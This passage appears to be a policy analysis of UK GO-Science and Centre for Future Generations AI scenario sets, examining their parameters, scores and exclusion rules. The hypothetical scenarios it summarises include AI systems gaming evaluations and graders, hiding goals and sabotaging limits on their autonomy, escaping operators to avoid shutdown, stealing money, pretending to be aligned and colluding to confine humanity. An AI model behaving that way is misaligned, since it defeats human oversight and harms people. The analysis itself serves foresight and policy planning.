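| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 (higher) | 5 (open) | 1 (less safe) | 2 (lower) | 1 (lower) |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 (higher) | 1 (controlled) | 5 (more safe) | 3 (midway) | 1 (lower) |
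| AI "Wild West" | 3 (midway) | 5 (open) | 2 (less safe) | 3 (midway) | 2 (lower) |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 (higher) | 1 (controlled) | 4 (more safe) | 5 (higher) | 2 (lower) |
| AI Disappoints | 1 (lower) | 1 (controlled) | 4 (more safe) | 2 (lower) | 3 (midway) |

In **Unpredictable Advanced AI**, a chip shortage in the mid-2020s pushes open-source developers towards methods that need less computing power. Late in the decade they combine several narrow systems into highly capable autonomous agents. The big laboratories catch up within a few weeks, but by then attackers have the new tools, which nobody can take back. Cyber-attacks hit public services, and by 2030 intelligence agencies know of terrorist groups developing biological weapons. Researchers also use the agents to discover vaccines and materials for storing energy.

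**AI Disrupts the Workforce** also starts with a shortage, this time of data centres and good training text. Large companies respond by building specialised systems, some of which control robots and vehicles. These systems do what their operators expect, and employers use them to replace staff in accounting, transport, IT and other sectors. Unemployment and poverty rise, and the public turns against AI.

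In the **AI "Wild West"**, many suppliers, including companies in authoritarian states, offer moderately capable systems. Criminals clone voices and faces to commit fraud, and governments use AI for espionage. No single system is especially dangerous, but the police cannot keep up with so much misuse from so many sources.

**Advanced AI on a Knife Edge** begins when a large company launches a system it describes as AGI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises it is being tested. People and businesses already depend on advanced AI, so pausing it would be hard. Some of the experts thought a catastrophic or revolutionary outcome implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

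In **AI Disappoints**, systems keep making factual errors and struggle with multi-step tasks. Investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing, and many start-ups fail, which leaves the big companies in control. Safety researchers use the slower pace to make some breakthroughs.

When GO-Science put detail back into the scenarios, some ended up with a score of 3 on one or more axes. A 3 lies halfway between the two ends of an axis, so it matches neither value on the original map. Only Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge match exactly one of the 32 configurations. The "Wild West" scores 3 on two axes, so it could have come from any of four. The pairs of values that the team checked therefore differ slightly from those in the finished scenarios.

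The scores are also hard to interpret because each axis combines several things. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, companies deploy AI widely, yet the scenario scores only 3 for use, probably because the higher end of that axis includes a happy public and this public is angry. No score on the axis describes a technology that is both widely used and widely resented. GO-Science partly fixed this in its 2026 revision by giving labour displacement its own axis.

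The safety scores have a similar problem. AI Disrupts the Workforce gets the top score of 5, although companies in it let AI make decisions about people without effective checks for bias. Advanced AI on a Knife Edge scores 4, which ranks it among the safer scenarios, although GO-Science considers it the most likely to end in catastrophe. Evaluators in that scenario have little confidence that they could detect deception.

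### What the rejected pairs could have been

The final scenarios narrow down the missing list. If scores of 1 and 2 count as one end of an axis and 4 and 5 as the other, the five scenarios contain 24 of the 40 pairs between them, and the team presumably did not reject any of those. Of the other 16, experts rated five as strongly coherent. That leaves 11 candidates:

- lower capability with higher use, higher cooperation or lower cooperation
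- higher capability with higher cooperation
- open access with more safe systems, higher use or higher cooperation
- controlled access with less safe systems
- less safe systems with higher use or higher cooperation
- lower use with higher cooperation

Rejecting four pairs from this list is enough to leave exactly 13 configurations. One such set is higher use with lower capability, higher use with less safe systems, higher cooperation with less safe systems, and higher cooperation with open access. The published reasons give some support for rejecting each pair, except perhaps the first. But other sets of four also leave 13, so nobody can reconstruct the actual list of rejected pairs from the totals.

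The team accepted a combination of high capability and open access in Unpredictable Advanced AI, although experts associated higher capability with controlled access and open access with lower capability. In the scenario's narrative, the chip shortage and the switch to cheaper methods make this combination possible. GO-Science also expected a few companies to remain at or near the frontier, and the narrative is consistent with this because the big companies catch up within weeks.

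The AI Disappoints scenario also departs from the experts' pairings. The experts linked lower capability with open access and poor safety, but this scenario has controlled access and fairly good safety. The narrative is less convincing here because slow progress gives open-source developers room to catch up, yet the access score is still 1.

The team does not seem to have rejected pairs merely for being unusual. That standard makes sense for a map meant to prepare a government for surprises, but without a list of rejected pairs, readers cannot check whether the team applied it throughout.

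### No new UK policy and no benign future

GO-Science wrote all five scenarios "policy off", assuming no new action by the UK government, and chose to leave out any future that was largely benign.

The scenarios are "policy off", meaning they assume no new action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies in them. An official who wants to know what a new AI law would achieve in the "Wild West" scenario needs a version of that future without the law. This assumption makes the scenarios artificial, and GO-Science accepts that the UK government is very unlikely to do nothing before 2030. The assumption applies only to the UK government, so other countries can still change their regulations and companies can still agree on safety checks.

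This is partly why GO-Science omitted benign futures. Most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act to manage AI's risks and secure its benefits. If they are right, a future without new policy is unlikely to go well. GO-Science also wanted scenarios that would challenge policymakers and, in some cases, make them uncomfortable.

GO-Science does not consider good futures implausible, and a separate part of the report describes one in which AI raises productivity, helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, speeds up medical research and gives people more free time. It suggests using this future for "backcasting", in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

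Still, the omission leaves a coherent part of the map out of the scenarios. An example is a future with controlled access, more safe systems, higher use and higher cooperation. Experts rated five of the six pairs of these values as strongly coherent, and the sixth, controlled access with more safe systems, occurs in three of the final scenarios. Yet no scenario combines all four values, and none scores above 3 for cooperation. This is probably because such a future would be of little use for testing policy, but a reader who saw only the five scenarios might think the experts had found close cooperation unrealistic.

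This also weakens GO-Science's finding that stronger international cooperation is a "low regret" policy because it would help in all five scenarios. That may well be true, but none of the scenarios has high cooperation to compare the others with, so the finding rests on the scenario writers' judgement. The scenarios also can't show officials whether a strict policy would hold back useful technology in a future where AI was going well.

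### What members of the public thought

GO-Science also wanted to know how the public would react to the scenarios. Working with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, it commissioned the research company Thinks to bring together 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each attended two workshops, one in person and one online.

Participants agreed that safety mattered more than capability or wide use. They worried most about crime, mass unemployment and the benefits being shared unfairly. They held government and regulators responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs. Medical research was among the benefits they found easiest to appreciate.

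Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, which frightened them less than the others. Some were content to waste money on disappointing technology if that meant avoiding the risks. They considered AI Disrupts the Workforce inevitable and Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible, and some said it was already starting to happen. Opinions were mixed on whether Advanced AI on a Knife Edge and AI Disappoints were plausible.

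Thirty-two people cannot represent the country, and GO-Science acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. Participants already expressed more concern than excitement before they read the scenarios, but the scenarios must have encouraged further pessimism, since GO-Science designed them to contain problems.

The discussion of priorities did not quite match the map either. Thinks asked participants to weigh safety, capability, use and "constraints", which it expanded to include laws and regulation. Participants liked constraints because they thought these would make AI safer. This suggests support for regulation, but it does not show that they wanted a few large companies to control access to AI, as the corresponding end of GO-Science's axis describes.

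## The UK government's 2026 revision: six parameters on a five-point scale

In June 2026 GO-Science published a new edition of its scenarios, which still describe the world in 2030. It worked with DSIT and the government's AI Security Institute, and held workshops with officials from across government. It rewrote all five narratives and the evidence behind them but kept much of the design, including the assumption that the UK government takes no new action.

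### Changes to the parameters

After comments from peer reviewers, GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth parameter. In 2023, the parameter for use, now called adoption, covered both how widely people use AI and what AI does to their jobs. The ends of the new adoption axis don't mention public feeling either, so a scenario can combine very wide use with mass protests. Adoption and displacement are closely related but can diverge, as in Augmented Growth, a new scenario with high adoption and fairly low displacement.

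GO-Science also moved constraints, such as shortages of chips and data, out of the ownership parameter and into capability, which they affect more directly. On the 2023 map, any future in which a few companies controlled AI also had to have scarce chips. The remaining parameter, distribution and model access, covers competition at the frontier, the gap between open-weight and closed models, and public access to the best systems.

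The old safety parameter is now called security. It has four parts: alignment, human control, interpretability (how well people can understand a model's reasoning) and malicious use. One score covers all four, so it may not show which one has gone wrong. A score of 2 could describe obedient systems that criminals seriously misuse, or systems that are hard to misuse but pursue goals their developers never intended. A government would need different policies for each case.

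### What the scores mean

GO-Science also used scores from 1 to 5 in 2023, but it built the scenarios by combining pairs of extremes and scored them afterwards. The 2026 edition defines each axis as a five-point scale from the start.

| Parameter | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Constraints slow progress; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones; it supports discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself or keep learning after release | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, learns from mistakes and produces breakthrough insights |
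| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier; closed models are far ahead | Many companies and countries compete; open-weight models are about as good as closed ones |
| Security | AI often acts in unintended ways and evades control; severe malfunctions and misuse are widespread | AI acts as intended and stays under control; malfunctions and misuse are rarer and milder |
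| Adoption | Regular use, but mainly for certain tasks and sectors, with tight limits on autonomy | AI is embedded throughout the economy and daily life, with wide access and autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly assists workers and creates many new roles | AI mostly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over military AI leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains | Rivalry continues, but countries agree on shared standards |

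Six scales of five points allow 5⁶ = 15,625 configurations. Six pairs of extremes would allow only 64.

The finer scale is less exact than it looks, because the table mostly defines only the ends. Only capability has a full description of a middle level, in which progress continues at its recent pace. The scenarios use only 1, 3 and 5 for capability, so in practice it has three values.

The numbers also don't measure distance. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmarks can show that one AI model is better than another, but not by how much. Likewise, a 5 for capability is higher than a 3, but the step from 3 to 5 need not equal the step from 1 to 3.

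The ends of the scale are also relative to 2026 and to what seemed plausible for 2030. GO-Science explains that a 1 for capability still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". A 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security leaves room for some malicious use. Scores from the two editions are hard to compare because a 1 for capability in 2023 described systems that only responded to requests.

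### Five configurations out of 15,625

GO-Science says it used the same methodology as in 2023. It describes eliminating incoherent combinations and holding an expert vote for the first edition, but reports no rejected pairs, shortlist or vote for the second. For the 2026 edition, the team reviewed the parameters, updated the axes, and wrote narratives from research and expert advice, then tested them in workshops and through peer review.

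The team almost certainly wrote the five configurations directly, four of them as revisions of older scenarios. A full cross-consistency assessment would have required 375 judgements, because the six parameters form 15 pairs and each pair has 25 combinations of values.

These are the scores in the scenario texts:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
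|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In **Slow Burn**, progress slows after 2028 because chips and specialised data run short and current model designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code, but organisations give it little autonomy, partly because of public opposition. Job losses mostly affect junior staff. A fall in the AI market ruins many start-ups, and China narrows the United States' lead.

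**Open Frontier** has the same level of capability, but a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models, and Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. States and criminal groups automate cyber-attacks that last for weeks. Even at the lowest level on the capability axis, some AI systems escape their operators, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

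In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, so unemployment stays stable while wages rise. After several dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to verify compliance.

AI is equally capable in **Transformation Economy**, but two American companies dominate the market and employers automate whole roles. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. UK unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

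**Take-Off** begins when automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls access to them. The leading system acquired hidden goals in training and sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in an arms race with China.

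The 2026 revision improves on 2023 by keeping capability constant within two pairs of scenarios. A reader can compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy and see that the same technology may produce very different labour markets. But the two scenarios also differ in distribution and cooperation, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

GO-Science again lists which ends of the axes tend to go together, with more caveats than in 2023, but it did not use the list to rule out combinations. For example, it links insecure systems with low labour displacement because people would supervise such systems more closely, yet Take-Off has the lowest security and the highest displacement. In that scenario, the system hides its goals, so people trust it with their work. The reason given for pairing open access with low cooperation, that lower computing costs would help open-source developers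 catch up, is unrelated to cooperation between countries.

### What survived from 2023

An annex matches the new scenarios with the old ones. This table compares their scores on the five parameters that both editions share, using the 2026 names:

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Distribution 1 to 3; adoption 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Capability 3 to 1 |
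| Augmented Growth | None | New |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capability 4 to 3; security 5 to 4; adoption 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Distribution 1 to 2; security 4 to 1; adoption 5 to 4; cooperation 2 to 1 |

The annex leaves out four of these changes: the lower capability and security scores in Transformation Economy, and the changes to distribution and adoption in Take-Off. It also gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, where the scenario text has a 3.

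The new security score for Take-Off corrects the oddly high score that Advanced AI on a Knife Edge received in 2023. The revision keeps the themes of open-model misuse, mass automation and systems that evaluators cannot trust.

GO-Science added Augmented Growth, a cooperative future missing in 2023, to balance risks with opportunities. The scenario fits awkwardly with the assumption of no new UK policy, because the countries that set its safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK.

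The main scenario lost in the revision is Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which open-source developers built highly capable agents. GO-Science says it merged this scenario into Take-Off because the two overlapped. But Take-Off keeps only the dangerous behaviour and not the open models, because its leading developers have stopped releasing them. In the new set, the only scenario with a distribution score above 3 has the lowest capability.

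This leaves out a future that GO-Science's own evidence makes plausible. GO-Science cites an estimate that open-weight models match the best closed ones after about three months. If that gap persisted while capability rose, anyone with enough computing power could soon run a very capable model.

### Testing the bottom of the capability axis

GO-Science tried to keep the scenarios from becoming outdated by describing outcomes in 2030 rather than particular models. But the lower bound for capability, that AI in 2030 "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs", could be outdated well before then.

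According to GO-Science's evidence, AI was already close to this limit in some fields by June 2026. Narrow systems, built for one kind of task, had enabled scientific breakthroughs. General-purpose systems struggled to produce original insights but showed early signs of progress. AI had also enabled at least one moderate breakthrough in AI research.

AI is most likely to pass the limit first in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers automatically. This gives developers reliable feedback for training at scale. Hypotheses and experimental designs are harder to check, so it is harder to train AI to produce them.

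Whether AI has passed the bound also depends on what "drive" means. A system that solves a problem chosen by people has not set the direction of research. But it may still have produced a new idea, and in GO-Science's longer description of this level, AI is "limited at producing novel insights". That description lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields where AI outperforms experts. Mathematics is added only at level 3.

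Another part of the bound is that AI struggles with longer, open-ended tasks and is not fully reliable. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But models still struggled with some open-ended work. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.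 Time horizons also measure what models can do about half the time, which is far from full reliability.

The growth rate of the time horizon matters more for the map than its length on any one date. In its evidence on capability, GO-Science cites a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks, or 3.3-fold growth in a year. Newsroom America reports that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, or 8-fold growth in a year. At level 3, AI completes tasks that take a person a month or more. If a month is 160 working hours and the horizon keeps doubling every four months from the 12 hours of February 2026, it will reach 160 hours after about 15 months, around May 2027.

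The starting figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every four months, that would shift the date by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A larger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks will carry over to the broader work that level 3 describes.

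In the lower bound, constraints also slow progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is evidence against this for now. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also doesn't refute Slow Burn or Open Frontier, where progress slows only after 2028.

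### What to do when a bound expires

AI is unlikely to lose an ability it has gained, so if it passes a 2030 minimum early, that minimum no longer describes a possible future. Deleting level 1 would remove 3,125 configurations, a fifth of the total, and two of the five scenarios. But deleting it would be a mistake because progress could still slow down.

The definition combines a rate of progress with a list of things AI cannot do, and the list goes out of date as AI improves. "Constraints slow progress" can remain true however capable AI becomes, so an analyst could keep that part and rewrite the list based on what AI can do at the time.

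The other scores would then need checking. In Slow Burn, displacement stays low partly because AI cannot do certain kinds of work. If the slowdown began from a higher level, more jobs would be at risk, and the displacement score of 1 might no longer fit.

The Department of Health and Social Care avoided the problem when it adapted the scenarios for its planning. It assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This suited its main question, how the health system would use advanced AI, but left the department with no scenario in which progress slows.

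### Limitations and the link between capability and adoption

GO-Science acknowledges several gaps. The parameters do not directly cover effects on society, such as those on loneliness, inequality or education, although the narratives mention some of them. The work on employment focuses more on how many jobs disappear than on the quality of those that remain. Shortages of energy, data and computing power could limit AI use in many more futures than the scenarios suggest. Public trust might be decisive, particularly if it led governments to intervene, but the scenarios do not cover UK intervention.

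The assumption that shapes the map most is that more capable AI will be adopted more widely, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. GO-Science acknowledges that restricted access, regulation or slow-moving organisations could keep adoption low even if capability is high, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. But every one of its five scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The scenarios therefore omit the 5,625 configurations, 36 per cent of the map, that combine capability of 3 or more with adoption of 3 or less.

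## The Centre for Future Generations: nine yes-or-no parameters and published exclusion rules

Unlike GO-Science, which never published the combinations it rejected, CFG published its exclusion rules, so readers can rebuild its map and count the remaining configurations. Nine parameters with two values each give 2⁹ = 512 configurations, and four rules reduce these to 210. CFG then grouped these by judgement into about ten narratives. Some of the rules, as printed, remove different futures from the ones CFG describes.

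*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the finished scenarios, five in all, with two endings each. CFG worked on the project from August 2024 to April 2025 and wrote mainly for policymakers. It calls its approach "blended and pragmatic" and doesn't present it as a method that others could simply copy.

### From 25 candidates to nine parameters

CFG says it started with 25 candidate parameters, but its tables list only 22. To qualify, a factor had to be relevant to decisions, meaning that a change in it could, for example, redirect billions in AI investment or reshape international agreements.

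CFG then filtered the candidates for causal independence, looking for factors in the middle of the causal chain. It calls a factor upstream if it matters mainly through its effect on other parameters, and downstream if it mostly results from them. A global recession is upstream because developers would find it harder to raise money, which would make automated AI research less likely. Job loss is downstream because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

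CFG set aside ten upstream factors, including a public backlash, a Chinese move against Taiwan and the 2024 US presidential election, which took place during the project. The three downstream factors were job loss, rapid uptake of AI, and AI strong enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

Takeoff speed is also missing from the nine parameters, so a three-week takeoff and a three-year one can have the same configuration. CFG defines a "discontinuous take-off" as a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, and classes it as upstream because it mostly raises the chance of misalignment. This classification is odd because the jump can only begin once AI has automated much of AI research, which is itself one of the nine parameters.

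| Parameter | The value is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs, and roughly match people on benchmarks of agency |
| Automated AI research | Agents can speed up the entire process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
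| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed frontier models and biological design tools can prevent misuse that causes over 1 million deaths, over 100 billion in economic damage (CFG gives no currency) or a change of over 3 per cent in election outcomes |
| Scalable alignment | There is a known method that makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when they are too capable for people to give accurate feedback |
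| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One company, government project or multilateral consortium is at least one year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | The weights of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP are public |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects (over $10 billion, nationalisation or far-reaching partnerships with companies) to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
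| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above a certain threshold |

FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs when it trains a model.

These thresholds make the map easier to check than GO-Science's five-point scales. In CFG's Take-off scenario, for example, AI agents double the pace of algorithmic work by mid-2026, but a shortage of computing power limits overall progress to 1.5 times its earlier rate. Automated AI research is still a "no" at that point, and becomes a "yes" in 2027, when agents triple the pace of research and development.

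The threshold for open weights works less well because it measures the size of the training run and leaves out efficiency. It is about twice the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that CFG gives for the largest training run of 2024. In its background research, CFG reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4o with a fraction of the computing power. An open model trained with so little computing power could be very useful to criminals and still not count as powerful.

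The nine parameters also influence each other, and CFG claims only that they are as independent as possible. Its reasons for choosing them describe some of these links. Open weights make misuse more likely and limit how far one developer can pull ahead. A front-runner has more time to work on alignment, and an arms race tempts developers to cut corners on safety.

### Four rules and 210 configurations

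To shorten the list, CFG judged pairs and triples of values and discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Its methodology page gives four rules:

| Excluded combination, as printed | CFG's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | AI is less likely to become highly capable without automated research, so alignment matters less |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | Companies lead AI development, so there can't be both a front-runner and a narrow US lead unless an agreement coordinates development |
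| Powerful open-weight models, insufficient guardrails | Futures in which people misuse open models matter more for policy than futures in which they don't |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated AI research | AI is unlikely to become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings |

The rules divide the parameters into four groups, and no rule connects one group with another. This makes it possible to count the surviving configurations by hand:

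- **Agents.** No rule mentions them, so both values remain.
- **Automated research, alignment and rivalry.** With automated research, alignment and rivalry can each take either value, which gives four combinations. Without it, alignment must be "yes" and rivalry "no", which adds one more, for a total of five.
- **Front-runner, US lead and agreement.** One of the eight combinations goes and seven remain.
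- **Open weights and guardrails.** One of the four combinations goes and three remain.

The total is the product of these numbers:

2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210

CFG's exclusion rules keep 41 per cent of the combinations in the map, far more than the 1 to 10 per cent that Ritchey considers typical. Dropping only the rule on open weights would raise the number of combinations kept to 280, dropping only the one on front-runners would raise it to 240, and dropping either of the other two alone would raise it to 252.

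The rules mostly exclude futures with slower progress, although CFG never judged slow progress to be unlikely. Half of the original 512 configurations have no automated AI research, compared with only 42 of the 210 that remain, because two of the four rules exclude only configurations without it.

### Rules that don't match their reasons

The rule on open weights has one value reversed. CFG says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. Guardrails work in those futures, so the rule should exclude open weights combined with guardrails set to "yes". The current page still sets guardrails to "no". Applied literally, the rule removes every future in which open models spread and guardrails fail, which are the futures CFG wanted to keep.

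This is probably a notation error. The printed value would be correct if the parameter had originally been misuse, with "yes" meaning that it happens. CFG's stories also match the explanation, because criminals and terrorists misuse open models in both Decentralised Mayhem and Take-off. Reversing the value leaves the total at 210, but all 70 configurations with open weights would then have failing guardrails.

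Even the corrected rule wouldn't do quite what CFG describes. The guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, and safeguards on a closed model don't stop someone from misusing an open one. The map would need a separate parameter for misuse.

The rule on front-runners is harder to interpret because CFG defines the narrow US lead as less than one year in the table of parameters but as at least one year in the explanation of the rule. The table must be right, because under the other definition the rule would remove every American front-runner in a world without an agreement, which CFG can't have intended.

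Under the table's definition, the rule makes sense for an American front-runner. A developer a year ahead of all its competitors is also a year ahead of the Chinese ones, so the US lead cannot be narrow. The exception for multilateral agreements also makes sense, because an international project could be far ahead while American and Chinese developers were level with each other.

But the front-runner could also be Chinese. The leading American developer would then be behind, which literally counts as "less than 1 year ahead", so the rule removes a future that the definitions allow. CFG might reply that a narrow US lead implies that the US is leading. A Chinese front-runner would then survive the rule, but with the same value as a US lead of several years, which is almost the opposite situation. CFG may have thought a Chinese lead too unlikely in 2025. That would have been a defensible empirical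 judgement, but the reason CFG gives is that companies lead AI development, which does not address which country those companies are from.

The alignment rule is also strange if taken literally. It removes futures with neither automated AI research nor a method for scalable alignment, but the world had neither when CFG wrote the rule. All 42 surviving configurations without automated research include a solution to alignment, although neither of CFG's two slower scenarios mentions one. CFG probably meant that alignment makes so little difference in these futures that one configuration can represent the cases with and without a solution. Merging them is reasonable, and the number of configurations is the same whichever one is kept.

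The rivalry rule fits CFG's explanation for it but conflicts with the Arms Race scenario, which depends on the rule most. CFG argues that governments would not feel enough urgency to nationalise AI companies if progress were slow. In Özcan and colleagues' account of the scenario, both governments start their projects in the second half of 2026, after an American model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. AI does not dramatically speed up AI research until about a year later, so until then the scenario has a configuration that the rule excludes. Leaders might well start racing because they expect automated research, before anyone has achieved it.

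There is also a case for a fifth rule, excluding configurations in which AI can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do five-step tasks from ordinary jobs. This would remove 84 of the 210 configurations, leaving 126. The combination is at least as doubtful as some of the pairs that CFG rejected, though it isn't strictly impossible, since a system built for research might fail at booking travel or filling in forms.

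### From 210 configurations to ten narratives

The exclusion rules shrank the map by a factor of about 2.4. CFG then grouped what remained by discussion, which shrank the map by a further factor of 21. Its team chose "must-have" states of the world and asked whether changing other parameters would make a difference to policymakers. If not, it merged the variations into an existing narrative.

CFG gives the example of US-China escalation, which it defined by automated AI research, a narrow US lead and no treaty. These three values fit 24 of the 210 configurations. The team considered whether open weights or scalable alignment would change the story enough to justify a separate narrative. CFG doesn't report which configurations went into which narrative, and in this example the page has an ellipsis where the parameter values should be.

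CFG writes that it did not aim for a fixed number of scenarios but wanted no more than ten, to avoid overwhelming readers. It acknowledges that some variations disappeared in the process.

None of the ten endings describes a developer a full year ahead of everyone else, although 90 of the 210 configurations have such a front-runner. CFG included the front-runner parameter because a long lead could give a developer time to work on alignment and make it easier for governments to intervene. No exclusion rule removed these futures, so someone who checked only the rules would not notice that they were missing.

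### Five scenarios with two endings each

The companies in the stories are fictional. FrontierAI is the leading American developer, OmniAI is an American company that publishes its weights, and UnboundAI is their main Chinese rival.

In **Plateau**, developers run out of high-quality training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. FrontierAI gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the ending A Bright Winter, the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but cheap, useful tools spread and people have time to adapt. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds and OmniAI releases a comparable open-weight model four months later. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards, and hackers use the altered versions to attack companies and local governments.

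In **Big AI**, a few American companies control capable agents that still need supervision. AI speeds up AI research by only 50 per cent. In The Agent Economy, agents do an estimated 40 per cent of cognitive work in the United States by 2029, and unemployment rises among graduates. In Silicon Blackmail, the companies threaten to leave Europe if the EU tightens its data protection rules, and the EU backs down.

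These two endings differ between versions. In the current web edition of *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Silicon Blackmail ends with the EU refusing to yield and American companies starting to suspend their services. The Agent Economy now has European and community-built open models that are only slightly worse than the American ones, and no wave of serious misuse follows. That comes close to the combination CFG said it would leave out. In a July 2026 grant report, CFG mentions revising the published scenarios as AI developed, but it does not list the changes.

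In **Diplomacy**, an accident prompts governments to begin cooperating on safety. In late 2027 Nova, an agent made by FrontierAI, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, before the company shuts it down. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems and solve the alignment problem, and a treaty then allows a few licensed companies to build very advanced models. In Unstable Pause, the US and China stop their companies from releasing stronger models but continue developing them in secret. Outside safety researchers cannot study the newest systems, alignment falls behind, and by 2031 both countries are loosening the restrictions.

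In **Arms Race**, the US and China set up secret state programmes, and China steals the weights of American models. China later proposes a pause in military AI, which the US refuses because neither side could verify it. Hot War begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and escalates within seconds because both armies have automated much of their command. In Multipolar World, a blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear standoff and then an uneasy truce, with international auditors stationed in data centres.

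**Take-off** is the fastest scenario. By late 2028, FrontierAI and UnboundAI have automated almost all of their research. UnboundAI publishes the weights of two superintelligent models, and terrorists use one of them to design a virus, which governments barely contain. In The Cognitive Revolution, AI systems run a highly abundant economy and broadly look after human interests. In Loss of Control, the systems were only pretending to be aligned. They have different goals, so they negotiate with each other and build a joint successor, which confines humanity to protected zones.

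Both endings of a scenario share the same history up to a certain date, so they are easier to compare than GO-Science's separate stories. In Plateau, the split depends on the result of one training run. In Take-off, it depends on whether the systems were aligned all along, which nobody in the story can tell when the endings diverge in 2030. A government in Take-off would have to act before it knew which ending it was in.

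CFG plots the five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. Özcan and colleagues admit that neither axis is precisely defined. CFG had chosen morphological analysis to get beyond two axes, and the chart leaves out whether the US and China cooperate, the main difference between Diplomacy and Arms Race.

CFG also drew graphs of training compute and research automation for each scenario. It assumed that the computing power of the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with the other scenarios in between. It represented automation with estimated scores on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark that compares AI systems with human experts on seven machine learning research tasks. CFG based the figures on the stories, so they illustrate the scenarios but aren't evidence for them. CFG doesn't specify which RE-Bench score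 would correspond to the threefold speed-up that defines automated AI research on the map.

### The expert panel and later changes

CFG borrowed elements of the Delphi method, in which experts usually give their opinions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. It reports a panel of 20 but names 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. The panelists came from research groups, civil society and government, and CFG excluded anyone directly affiliated with the AI industry. Several worked on AI forecasting, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*. CFG notes that the experts do not necessarily endorse the scenarios.

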